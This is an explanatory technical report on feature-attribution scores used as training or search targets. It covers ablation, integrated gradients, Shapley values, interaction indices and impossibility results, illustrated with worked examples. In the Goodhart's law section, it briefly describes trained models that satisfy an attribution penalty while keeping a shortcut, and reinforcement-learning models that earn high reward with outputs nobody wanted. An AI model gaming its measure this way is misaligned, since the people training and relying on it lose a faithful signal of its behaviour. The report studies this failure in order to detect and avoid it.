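# Feature-attribution scores as training and search targets: when they mislead the learner

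## What attribution scores are and how they are used as targets

An attribution score measures how much one part of a machine-learning model's input, or one part of the model itself, contributed to an output. Researchers developed these scores to explain neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that nobody can interpret directly. If a network labels a photograph "fireboat", for example, the jets of water might receive the highest scores. Engineers now also use the scores as targets. They train a model until its scores match a pattern a person has chosen, or they rank a model's parts by score and keep the highest-scoring ones. This report uses "learner" to mean whatever is guided by the scores, whether that is a model in training, a selection procedure or a search.

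Attribution scores can be assigned to many kinds of unit. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that methods for quite different units share the same few techniques. An input unit may be a pixel, a word or a variable such as a patient's age. A unit inside the model may be a neuron, a layer or an attention head, which is a component of language models that moves information between words. The same arithmetic works for a single weight and for an internal feature, meaning a pattern of activity across many neurons that researchers treat as one thing. Training examples can also be scored, though measuring their effect directly requires retraining the model without them.

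### Four scores and one linear function

Measuring a unit's contribution requires some idea of what the output would have been without it. Most methods therefore fix a baseline, a neutral value that stands for the unit's absence. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) suggests a black image for vision models and, for text models, a vector of zeros in place of each word's encoding. Below, f is the model's output, x is the input with units x₁ to x_d, and x′ is the baseline.

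Ablation is the most direct score. It replaces one unit by its baseline value and records the change in output:

Aᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

When the unit is part of the input, the method is usually called occlusion. In images, this can simply mean covering a patch with a grey square. Each unit requires one extra run of the model, which means many runs when the units are pixels or weights.

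Gradient times input is much cheaper. The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes as xᵢ changes, and a single backward pass through the network gives it for every unit at once. The score multiplies this rate by the unit's distance from its baseline:

Gᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the gradient taken at x

With a baseline of zero, this score is the input times the gradient. It is a first-order approximation of ablation because it assumes that the gradient stays constant between x and the baseline.

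Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to relax that assumption. Their method averages the gradient along the straight path from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations along the path approximate the integral. The resulting scores satisfy completeness, meaning they add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's outputs at the input and the baseline.

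The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Start from the baseline and switch the units to their actual values one at a time, in some order. Note how much the output changes when unit i arrives, and average that change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of units that leaves out i, and f(S) is the output with the units in S at their actual values and all others at baseline. The fraction is the share of orderings of the units in which exactly the members of S come before i. Because d units form 2^d sets, exact computation is practical only for small d. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the limit at about 20 units, beyond which one has to sample.

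The linear function f = 3a + 2b illustrates all four. Its output is 5 at the input a = b = 1 and 0 at the baseline a = b = 0.

| Score | For a | For b |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Gradient times input | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 × (average of a constant 3) = 3 | 1 × (average of a constant 2) = 2 |
| Shapley value | average of 3 − 0 and 5 − 2 = 3 | average of 2 − 0 and 5 − 3 = 2 |

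The four scores agree here because the function is linear. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves that, on a linear function with a zero baseline, a method reduces to gradient times input if it satisfies completeness, gives zero to inputs that never affect the output, and scores a sum of functions by summing their scores. For smooth non-linear functions, under one further continuity condition, the paper bounds the difference from gradient times input by a quantity that grows with the function's second derivatives. Ablation does not satisfy completeness in general, but it gives the same scores here because deleting one term of a sum leaves the other term unchanged. The four scores can differ when the function curves or when its inputs interact, so that their joint effect is no longer the sum of their separate effects.

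Attribution scores depend on the baseline, even for a linear function. If the baseline moves to a = 1, b = 0, the score of a drops to 0 while the score of b stays at 2, although the model and the input are the same. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a ranking means little unless its assumptions are stated.

### Training targets and search targets

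A network learns by adjusting its weights to lower a number called the loss, which normally measures how wrong its predictions are. An attribution score becomes a training target when it enters that loss:

L = L_task + λ · L_explanation

The added term measures how far the model's attribution scores are from a desired pattern, and λ sets how much accuracy the designer will trade for a better match. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) presented an influential version of this idea in *Right for the Right Reasons*. They were concerned about models like one that other researchers had built to prioritise pneumonia patients, which treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Asthma did predict lower risk in the hospital records, because patients with asthma had received better care. Training on accuracy alone cannot remove such a rule, because it fits the data. A related problem is the shortcut, an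 input cue that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the intended task, such as a coloured marker at the edge of a skin photograph.

Ross and colleagues use a loss that penalizes the squared gradient of the model's log probabilities with respect to inputs that an annotator has marked as ones that should not matter for a given example. They chose not to increase the gradients on relevant inputs instead, because even a relevant input should often have a small gradient when the example is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be.

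The linear function shows why one would expect this to work. Suppose f = w_a·a + w_b·b and an annotator marks b as irrelevant. A penalty on the squared gradient with respect to b is then λ·w_b². Training can lower it only by shrinking w_b, which also shrinks the effect of b on the output. Ross and colleagues state the general assumption that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, then constraining the explanations should change the behaviour to match.

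Most scores used this way are gradient-based. Training has to differentiate the explanation term with respect to the weights, so designers usually pick a score that is itself differentiable (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*). *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) describes how the gradients of the two loss terms may point in different directions and lead the model to a poor solution. In reinforcement learning, where training raises a reward instead of lowering a loss, the score can be part of the reward. For instance, a model can receive a reward for each word in proportion to that word's score.

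Using scores as a search target does not change the loss. The scores rank candidates to decide which to keep, delete or test. A statistician with a thousand variables drops the lowest-scoring ones, and an engineer deletes the lowest-scoring weights to make a network smaller. In *Towards Rigorous Interpretations*, Afchar, Hennequin and Guigue (2021) regard this step as part of attribution itself, which they divide into scoring the features and then selecting a small subset by score. A search mostly needs the scores to put the candidates in the right order. They do so for f = 3a + 2b, where someone with room for only one variable keeps a and loses b's contribution of 2. Deleting several units from a linear function changes its output by exactly the sum of their scores, so the individual scores are enough to choose a set.

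Ranking a model's parts leaves the model unchanged, but training changes it at every step, so a score that was accurate when training began may be inaccurate by the end.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

A map of scores can look right to a person, and it can be right about the model, and neither guarantees the other. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use plausibility for how convincing an interpretation is to humans and faithfulness for how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Both have more measurable versions. People can mark the inputs on which a decision ought to rest (the field calls such an annotation a rationale), and plausibility is then the agreement between the map and the rationale. For faithfulness, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, remove the words that the explanation picks out and see how far the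 prediction falls:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

Here m(x) is the probability the model gives to its predicted class, and r is the set of words removed. This is an ablation of a group of words at once.

Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an interpretation of that prediction. Suppose the interpretation highlights the defendant's earlier convictions, but the model in fact relied on the defendant's postcode. The judge finds the interpretation convincing because a judge would also look at earlier convictions. Yet deleting the convictions from the input barely changes the prediction, while deleting the postcode lowers it sharply. The interpretation is plausible but unfaithful, which Jacovi and Goldberg call possibly the worst case, because the judge will act on it. An interpretation that highlighted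 the postcode would have been far more useful, even though it would have looked wrong.

Human judgement cannot settle whether an attribution map is faithful. If people could already tell how the model reasoned, Jacovi and Goldberg observe, they would not need the interpretation. That leaves indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out. In ablation tests, removing parts of an input may make it unlike anything in the network's training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the output may drop for that reason alone. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, rather than whether it is faithful at all.

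When L_explanation compares the model's attribution map with a human rationale, lowering this loss makes the map more plausible by construction. It can also change what the model relies on, but only if the map stays faithful throughout training.

### Three ways a learner can be misled

Using attribution scores as targets can fail because the score misstates a unit's effect, because the learner changes the score without changing the behaviour it was meant to represent, or because the score is accurate but the designer chose the wrong target pattern. A check that exposes one of these faults can miss the others.

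Sundararajan and colleagues give a simple example of a score that misstates an input's effect. Let f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore zero, and so is gradient times input, a problem called saturation. A search that ranked variables by this score would discard x, the only variable that affects the output. Integrated gradients gives the correct answer of 1, since the average slope along the path is ½ and 2 × ½ = 1, and ablation also gives 1. The error is present in a frozen model before any optimisation, so comparing the scores with real ablations will often reveal it, though ablation can also miss effects when inputs interact.

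Training can also make an initially accurate score misleading. In the earlier example, f = 3a + 2b, suppose b is a shortcut that is always 0 or 1 in the training data. The designer penalizes the gradient with respect to b, which is initially 2 and matches the effect of b. Training could reduce that effect, but it could also arrive at f = 3a + 2(3b² − 2b³). This function gives the same output as the old one whenever b is 0 or 1, so the task loss is unchanged. Its slope in b is 12b(1 − b), which is zero at both values, so the penalty vanishes even though changing b from 1 to 0 still lowers the output by 2.

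This is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) restates Marilyn Strathern's later generalization, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The same thing happens with rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when rewards stand in for human preference, a model under strong pressure to score well may find outputs that earn a high reward but are not what anyone wanted.

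How much damage this does depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises mathematical work by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka on selecting ever more strictly for a high measure. If the gap is more prone to extreme values than the goal is, further selection stops helping. If the gap's tail is heavier still, the expected value of the goal falls as the measure rises. A good attribution score after training is therefore weak evidence that the goal has been met, so someone has to alter the inputs and observe what the trained model does.

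The remaining fault lies in the pattern the designer requested, which can produce a poor result even when the score is accurate and the learner complies fully. The usual reasons, according to Dembinsky and colleagues, are that human rationales can be noisy, incomplete or too coarse, and that even a careful outline of an object need not match the evidence a network uses. DeYoung and colleagues note that a rationale normally marks enough evidence to support the answer, which may be much less than all the evidence. Someone annotating a hostile film review might stop after two damning sentences, and a loss that penalises attribution outside the marks then trains the model to ignore the rest of the review. Image annotations can similarly exclude useful context. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which the leaf also receives credit. The leaf is reasonable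 evidence for a cabbage butterfly, but a box drawn around the insect would exclude it. Partly for such reasons, Ross and colleagues penalised the marked inputs softly instead of removing them.

A search can also have a badly specified target. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which the properties that define the Shapley value do not make it a suitable criterion for choosing a subset of variables. The scores in these cases are correct Shapley values, but they divide credit among all the variables together, while the search is meant to find a few variables that would do well without the rest.

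## What the scores do when inputs interact

Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In a model that predicts bicycle rentals, for instance, wind might affect the prediction mainly on cold days. One can still compute separate scores for wind and temperature on a given day, but Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, point out that one cannot detect the interaction from those scores alone. They also distinguish interaction from correlation. Inputs interact because of how the model combines them, whether or not they rise and fall together in the data.

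### Interaction terms

The pairwise interaction compares four runs of the model. Write 1 for an input at its actual value and 0 for an input at its baseline:

I = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

The interaction between inputs a and b is the effect of adding a when b is present, f(1,1) − f(0,1), minus the effect of adding a when b is absent, f(1,0) − f(0,0). For the linear function f = 3a + 2b, it is (5 − 2) − (3 − 0) = 0. The interaction is positive when the inputs' joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects, and negative when it is smaller, as happens when either input alone would have been enough.

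For larger groups, one has to subtract whatever the smaller groups inside them already explain. The joint effect of a, b and c includes three individual effects and three pairwise interactions, and only the remainder is a three-way interaction. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, give the general formula, known as the Möbius transform:

h(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) f(T)

The sum runs over every subset T of the group S, with f(T) as in the formula for the Shapley value. Game theorists call these quantities Harsanyi dividends, or Harsanyi terms. The terms for all subsets of S, including the empty set, add up to f(S), so the full set of 2^d terms describes the model's output for every combination of present and absent inputs.

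Functional ANOVA, a technique from statistics, uses the same alternating sum but averages over data instead of inserting a fixed baseline. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) averages over data points that share the values of the inputs still present. This can create an interaction that is not in the model's formula. Suppose f = a + b, where b is always an exact copy of a and both have an average of zero. With a baseline of zero, there is no interaction. With *InstaSHAP*'s averages, the prediction is 2a when a, b or both are known, and 0 when neither is, so the interaction is 2a − 2a − 2a + 0 = −2a. Sarpong and Commey note that filling in absent inputs based on the present ones gives the same values as filling them in without regard to the present ones only when the inputs are independent.

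The Shapley value splits each term equally among its members:

φᵢ = Σ h(S) / |S|, over all groups S that contain i

Shapley values come from switching the inputs on one at a time and averaging over all possible orders. In each order, the term h(S) enters the output only when the last member of S is switched on, and that member gets credit for the whole amount. Each member is last equally often, so the average splits h(S) equally among them. Removing input i, however, eliminates every term that contains i, so its ablation score is the full sum of h(S) over those groups. A pairwise interaction therefore counts once in the total of the Shapley values and twice in the total of the ablation scores.

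### AND, OR and XOR

Three logical functions show how much this matters. AND outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, OR outputs 1 if at least one is, and XOR ("exclusive or") outputs 1 if exactly one is. All three output 0 at the baseline (0,0). The table gives the scores of a and b, in that order, at the input (1,1).

| Function | Output at (1,1) | Output after deleting one input | Interaction | Ablation | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
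|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: ab | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| OR: a + b − ab | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| XOR: a + b − 2ab | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

For OR, the gradient with respect to a is 1 − b, which is 0 at the input (1,1). Along the path from (0,0) to (1,1) it falls steadily from 1 to 0, so integrated gradients averages it to ½. Gradient times input matches ablation in all three rows because each formula is linear in each input taken separately. A trained network may produce the same outputs at the four binary inputs but different values between them, and then gradient times input can differ from ablation.

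AND and OR have identical Shapley values, although deleting one input changes the output of AND but not of OR. The scores alone therefore can't be used to find the smallest set of inputs that preserves the output, which is both inputs for AND and either one for OR. Checking completeness doesn't distinguish the two functions, because both pairs of scores correctly add up to 1.

Ablation does separate AND from OR, but acting on all the scores at once can remove inputs the output depends on. Both inputs of OR correctly score 0, because deleting either one alone leaves the output unchanged. Deleting both changes the output from 1 to 0. It is safer to delete one input and recompute the scores before deleting another. Once b is deleted, the function reduces to a, and a's ablation score becomes 1. This method requires a new round of model runs after every deletion.

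Shapley values mislead for XOR. At (1,1), with a baseline of (0,0), adding a first raises the output by 1 and adding it after b lowers the output by 1, so its average contribution is 0. By symmetry, b also scores 0. A search that deletes zero-scored inputs removes both, though the output depends on both. A check at (1,1) would miss the error because XOR outputs 0 there anyway. The error appears at (1,0) and (0,1), where the function should output 1.

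Interactions also let a model meet an attribution target during training while it keeps a shortcut. Suppose a legitimate cue a and a shortcut b always occur together in the training data, so the model sees only (1,1) and (0,0). If it learns OR, b has an ablation score of 0 on every training example, yet b alone still produces an output of 1. Gradient times input for b is also 0 on every training example. A penalty on the raw gradient, such as the one Ross and colleagues used, would still have some effect at (0,0), where the slope in b is 1.

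The Shapley value of b in OR is ½, which would reveal the shortcut. But training on Shapley values could produce f = 2a + b − 2ab. This function outputs 1 at (1,1) and 0 at (0,0), as the labels require, and its Shapley values at (1,1) are 1 for a and 0 for b, which is the pattern a designer would want. Yet it still outputs 1 at (0,1), where only the shortcut is present.

### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

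Some attribution methods have a further limit that would remain even without interactions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods that are complete and linear. Complete scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, which here may also be an average over a distribution. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), input j gets the same score as it would if f_j were the whole model. Integrated gradients has both properties under mild smoothness conditions, and so does SHAP, the most widely used method for computing Shapley values of model inputs.

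The theorem concerns what a person can infer from such scores about the model's behaviour near an example. Would the predicted chance of repaying a loan go up or down if the applicant's income were slightly higher? Bilodeau and colleagues consider any test that receives only the scores and chooses between two candidate behaviours. Its specificity is the probability of a correct verdict when one behaviour holds, and its sensitivity is the probability of a correct verdict when the other holds, each taken for the least favourable model. They prove that

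specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss that ignores the model achieves equality, so no test based on the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The theorem requires two conditions. First, the input must vary continuously around the example, and some of the baseline must lie outside the interval of interest. Second, the class of possible models must include functions that follow either candidate behaviour inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it. Moderately sized networks built from ReLU units, which are piecewise linear, meet the second condition.

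A model with one input shows the idea of the proof. Completeness fixes the score at f(x) − f(x′), where x is the input and x′ is the baseline, so the score depends on the function at only two points. Suppose the output is 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at an input of 1. The score is 1 whether the output is still rising at the input, has already levelled off at 1, or has overshot 1 and is coming back down. In general, one can fix the desired behaviour near the example and then tilt the function further away until the score reaches any chosen value. Linearity extends the construction to models with many inputs, by adding up such functions. Two models with opposite behaviours near the example can then have the same scores, so any test that uses only the scores must give the same result for both.

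The theorem limits what anyone can conclude from attribution methods that have both properties. Such methods exist, so Sarpong and Commey misread the result when they describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

The guarantee fails for the worst model in a class, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined typical models, in two ways. For the simple one-input functions axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, they prove that the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the true slope at least a quarter of the time, for suitable baselines. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and checked whether the scores showed the direction in which to change an input and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing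 in almost every test. Simpler local methods such as the gradient sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The image tests treated single pixels as inputs, which is a hard case because one pixel rarely matters much.

Researchers do make such inferences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival hazard ratio and so could be relaxed. But a criterion can have a Shapley value of zero and still affect the hazard ratio.

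Despite the theorem, all the methods still recover the behaviour of a linear model, and the gradient still correctly answers questions about sufficiently small changes. One can also always query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten inputs and a model whose output changes no faster than its inputs, roughly 20,000 runs are enough to detect a 1% response to a 5% change with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms.

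The theorem also doesn't rule out using these scores to predict the effect of resetting an input to its baseline. If a model is a sum of one-input functions, a complete and linear score with a single baseline equals the ablation effect. A search that deletes inputs can rely on the scores in that case, but their accuracy is no longer guaranteed when inputs interact. Training a model to ignore small changes in a marked region is different, because the designer wants to control the local behaviour itself.

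The theorem does not cover raw gradients, but they constrain a model very little. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be, measured by how well that set can fit random labels. They prove that the gradient at a point is uninformative if the model is known only to be differentiable, because the function can do almost anything a short distance away. Shapley values are likewise uninformative about arbitrary decision trees. Gradients become informative if the model has low slopes and little curvature, and Shapley values do if the trees are shallow. Another remedy is to require that the explanation hold throughout a neighbourhood. This suggests applying gradient penalties around the training examples as well as at them.

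Enouen and Liu conclude that Shapley values are enough to answer every question about a class of models if and only if the class has no interactions. This is compatible with Bilodeau and colleagues' result because they provide the scores at a single example, whereas Enouen and Liu treat the Shapley value as a function over all possible inputs. For a model without interactions, that function gives the whole contribution of each feature, up to a constant, but with interactions even the full function mixes different terms together.

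### How large the error of single-input scores must be

You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts Models*, ask how well any list of single-input scores could predict the effects of deleting inputs together. For scores α₁ to α_d and a deleted set S, they define the deletion error as

| f(x) − f(x without S) − Σ αᵢ |, summing over i in S

and add it up over all 2^d possible sets. A linear function has a total error of zero. The AND of d inputs does not. With every input at 1, deleting any non-empty set lowers the output by exactly 1, but no list of numbers has every one of its non-empty subsets adding up to 1.

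You et al. use linear programming to find the smallest achievable total. For 2 to 20 inputs, it grows roughly as e^(0.664d − 1.159), and they conjecture that the exponential growth continues. But much of that growth comes from the number of deletions, which doubles with each added input. At 20 inputs, the fitted minimum is about 184,000 over about a million deletions, or about 0.18 per deletion, compared with a true effect of 1.

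Ablation scores and Shapley values both do worse than this minimum. Each of the 20 inputs has an ablation score of 1, so the scores predict an effect of 10 for deleting ten inputs, and the average error over all deletions is 9. The Shapley values are 1/20 each, which gives an average error of about ½. This average is a harsh test for ablation because most of the deletions in it remove around half of the inputs. Ablation scores are exactly right for a search that deletes one input and then recomputes the scores.

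You et al. define the insertion error the same way, except that it starts from the baseline and adds inputs. For AND, scoring every input at zero gives a total error of 1, because the output stays at 0 until the last input is added. These scores are nearly perfect by this measure but useless as an explanation. For a sum of two products that share a third of the inputs, the minimum total error again appears to grow exponentially. But the fitted curve gives a total of only about 140 at 18 inputs, across more than 260,000 possible insertions, so the average error is tiny.

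Their remedy is to score groups of inputs. A group contributes its score only if all its members are present, so a single group with a score of 1 reproduces AND exactly. More generally, a polynomial whose products involve m different sets of inputs needs at most m groups. OR needs three, which are its Harsanyi terms: a and b with scores of 1 each, and the pair with a score of −1.

Finding good groups is harder without the formula. You et al. therefore build models that choose groups of pixels, make a prediction from each group separately and add the predictions up with weights. On ImageNet photographs, their model reached 88.8% accuracy, against 91.6% for the original network. It did best of the seven methods in tests that inserted or deleted whole groups, but deleting its top-scored pixels one by one lowered the prediction less than deleting those chosen by integrated gradients. The weights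 show how much each group counted but not how the pixels inside a group interact, because an ordinary network still processes each group.

### Scores for pairs and larger groups

A less drastic approach keeps the model as it is and adds scores for interactions. The Shapley interaction index averages the pairwise interaction over all possible sets of other inputs present. With only two inputs, it equals the interaction itself, which is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and −2 for XOR. This restores the distinction that Shapley values lose. However, it gives up completeness, because the single-input Shapley values already add up to the whole output and adding the interaction scores changes that total.

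Faith-Shap, the method of Tsai and colleagues, also restores completeness. It scores every group of inputs up to a chosen size so that the sums of the scores come as close as possible to the model's output across all sets of present inputs. The fit is weighted so that a maximum size of one gives ordinary Shapley values. Tsai and colleagues criticise an earlier complete method, the Shapley–Taylor index, for assigning too much to the largest groups it allows.

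Butler and colleagues extend integrated gradients by applying it twice. The score of an input is itself a function of the whole input, so one can attribute that score in turn. For a baseline of zero and inputs at 1, the term for a pair is

a_ij = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ st × ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (st·x) ds dt

Each input also has a term with itself. All the terms add up to the change in output, and the terms that involve input i add up to its integrated gradient. The table gives the scores of a, b and the pair, combining the equal terms for (a, b) and (b, a).

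| Function | Shapley values with interaction index | Faith-Shap up to pairs | Second-order integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ½, ½, 1 (sum 2) | 0, 0, 1 (sum 1) | ¼, ¼, ½ (sum 1) |
| OR | ½, ½, −1 (sum 0) | 1, 1, −1 (sum 1) | ¾, ¾, −½ (sum 1) |
| XOR | 0, 0, −2 (sum −2) | 1, 1, −2 (sum 0) | ½, ½, −1 (sum 0) |

Any of these would let a search tell the three functions apart. Faith-Shap reproduces the Harsanyi terms exactly here, and those terms give the result of every deletion. Second-order integrated gradients leaves part of the interaction in the single-input scores, so a and b each get ¼ in AND even though neither has any effect alone. It also needs second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. Such a network can compute AND as max(0, a + b − 1), but evaluating the formula at points along the path would give an interaction of zero.

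Faith-Shap scores can still mislead when a model has interactions among more inputs than the chosen size. Enouen and Liu prove that scores up to size k are enough to answer every question about a class of models only if the class has no interactions among more than k inputs. For the AND of three inputs, Faith-Shap limited to pairs gives each pair ½ and each single input −1/6, although no input ever lowers the output. Removing the inputs with negative scores would remove all three. Butler and colleagues recovered both two-way and three-way interactions from a model of a known formula, but the model had only eight inputs.

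Scoring larger groups takes a lot of computation. For d inputs, the number of scores for groups of up to k inputs is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(d, j) for j from 0 to k. With 100 inputs, there are 5,051 scores up to pairs and 166,751 up to triples. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs. The order-k version of integrated gradients fills an array of d^k entries. Exact Shapley-type indices, like Shapley values, are practical only for a few inputs, though Tsai and colleagues can estimate theirs by regression on a sample of input sets.

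Before doing any of this, one can check whether interactions matter. Enouen and Liu suggest training an additive model, a sum of one-input functions, on the same data. If it is as accurate as the original model, they regard Shapley values as generally trustworthy for that dataset. They report that additive models often suffice for tabular data but fall well short on photographs of birds. Equal accuracy is fairly weak evidence, since the original model can contain interactions that its task does not need. They also propose a stricter test, which is whether the additive model matches the original's individual predictions.

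Computing interactions only among the inputs with the highest individual scores saves computation, but it can exclude the inputs whose interactions matter most. For example, both inputs of XOR have a Shapley value of 0 and both inputs of OR have an ablation score of 0, so this method would skip both pairs.

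## How strongly inputs interact in trained networks

Single-input scores would be almost exact for a network whose inputs barely interact, and nearly useless for one that behaves like a large XOR of its inputs. Researchers measure how strongly inputs interact in real networks by masking many combinations of inputs and checking how well a simple formula predicts the outputs.

### Language models

In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", the praise depends on "never" and "fails" together. Single-word scores rate both words as positive, as Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, point out. Their method looks for such combinations by writing a model's output as a sum of Fourier terms:

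f(S) = Σ F(T) × (−1)^|S ∩ T|

Here S is the set of inputs left visible, and the sum runs over every set of inputs T. Masking or restoring one member of T changes the sign of the term for T. That term describes a single input if T has one member, and an interaction if T has more.

A text of 100 words has 2^100 such terms, so SPEX relies on most of them being close to zero. It picks masks that sum the coefficients in groups. When a group contains only one large coefficient, a planned series of changes to the masks flips that coefficient's sign in a pattern that depends on which inputs belong to T. SPEX uses an error-correcting code to recover T from this pattern.

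Kang and colleagues tested the resulting formulas on 10,000 new random masks per text. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the formula does no better than always guessing the average output. The table compares SPEX with Banzhaf values, which are single-input scores fitted to predict the output under random masks. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require counting, adding or sorting facts in a paragraph.

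| Task and model | Input length | Terms kept | R², SPEX | R², Banzhaf values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | 64–127 words | 118 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 8–15 sentences | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
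| DROP, Llama-3.2-3B | 32–63 words | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP, Llama-3.2-3B | 512–1,023 words | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The contributions of different Fourier terms to the variance add up, so the R² of the best single-input scores is the share of the variance due to single inputs. Interactions account for the rest, which is about a sixth for short film reviews and about half or more for short HotpotQA texts. The larger share for HotpotQA makes sense because its questions can't be answered from one sentence.

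The evidence for sparsity is good for short texts and weaker for long ones. A 2,000-word review is unlikely to contain fewer interactions than a 10-word one, so SPEX probably finds fewer terms in longer texts because of limits in what it can detect. The variance it leaves unexplained could come from many small terms or from a few very large groups. Kang and colleagues report that most terms have fewer than five members, but they set SPEX to search for groups of up to about five. Each explanation took between 16,000 and 43,000 runs of the model.

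Human annotators marked the sentences needed to answer HotpotQA questions, and SPEX recovered more of them than other interaction methods did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions this comparison because the annotations only list sentences, whereas SPEX is meant to find how parts of the input combine. The paper also notes that SPEX has been tried on only a handful of datasets.

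### Which terms to count

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has made a similar claim about Harsanyi terms. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) cites the group's earlier finding that nearly all of these terms are close to zero in a well-trained network. The group interprets the few large terms as representing concepts the network has learned.

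However, whether a function is sparse depends on which kind of terms it is written as a sum of. The AND of ten inputs has one Harsanyi term but 1,024 equally small Fourier terms. A ten-input XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, has only two Fourier terms but 1,023 Harsanyi terms, with magnitudes up to 512.

Harsanyi terms are also sensitive to noise. The term for a group of ten inputs adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so if the outputs have independent errors, the error in the term is typically 32 times as large as the error in a single output. A Fourier coefficient averages the outputs, which reduces the error. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm based on sparse Harsanyi terms failed in practice for this reason. A large Harsanyi term for a large group is therefore weak evidence of a learned concept unless the outputs are very precise.

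### Do interactions come with single effects?

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, provide evidence that cases like XOR, where inputs interact without having individual effects, are uncommon. They took the largest Fourier terms for film reviews and captioned photographs, removed one input at a time from each term's set, and checked whether the remaining set was also among the largest terms. It was, on average, in more than 80% of cases.

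This pattern supports limiting the search for interactions to high-scoring inputs if the scores average over many masks, as Banzhaf values do, but not if they come from ablation. For example, OR fits the pattern because each input has its own Fourier term, but ablation gives both inputs a score of 0.

ProxySPEX uses the pattern to save computation. It fits boosted decision trees to the model's outputs under random masks, then computes the Fourier terms from the trees, which build up interactions one input at a time. It matched SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs, and about 200 terms were enough for reviews and captions. It predicted outputs roughly 15 to 25% more faithfully than LASSO regression restricted to single-input terms. The trees did poorly in simulations with large five-way interactions and no smaller ones.

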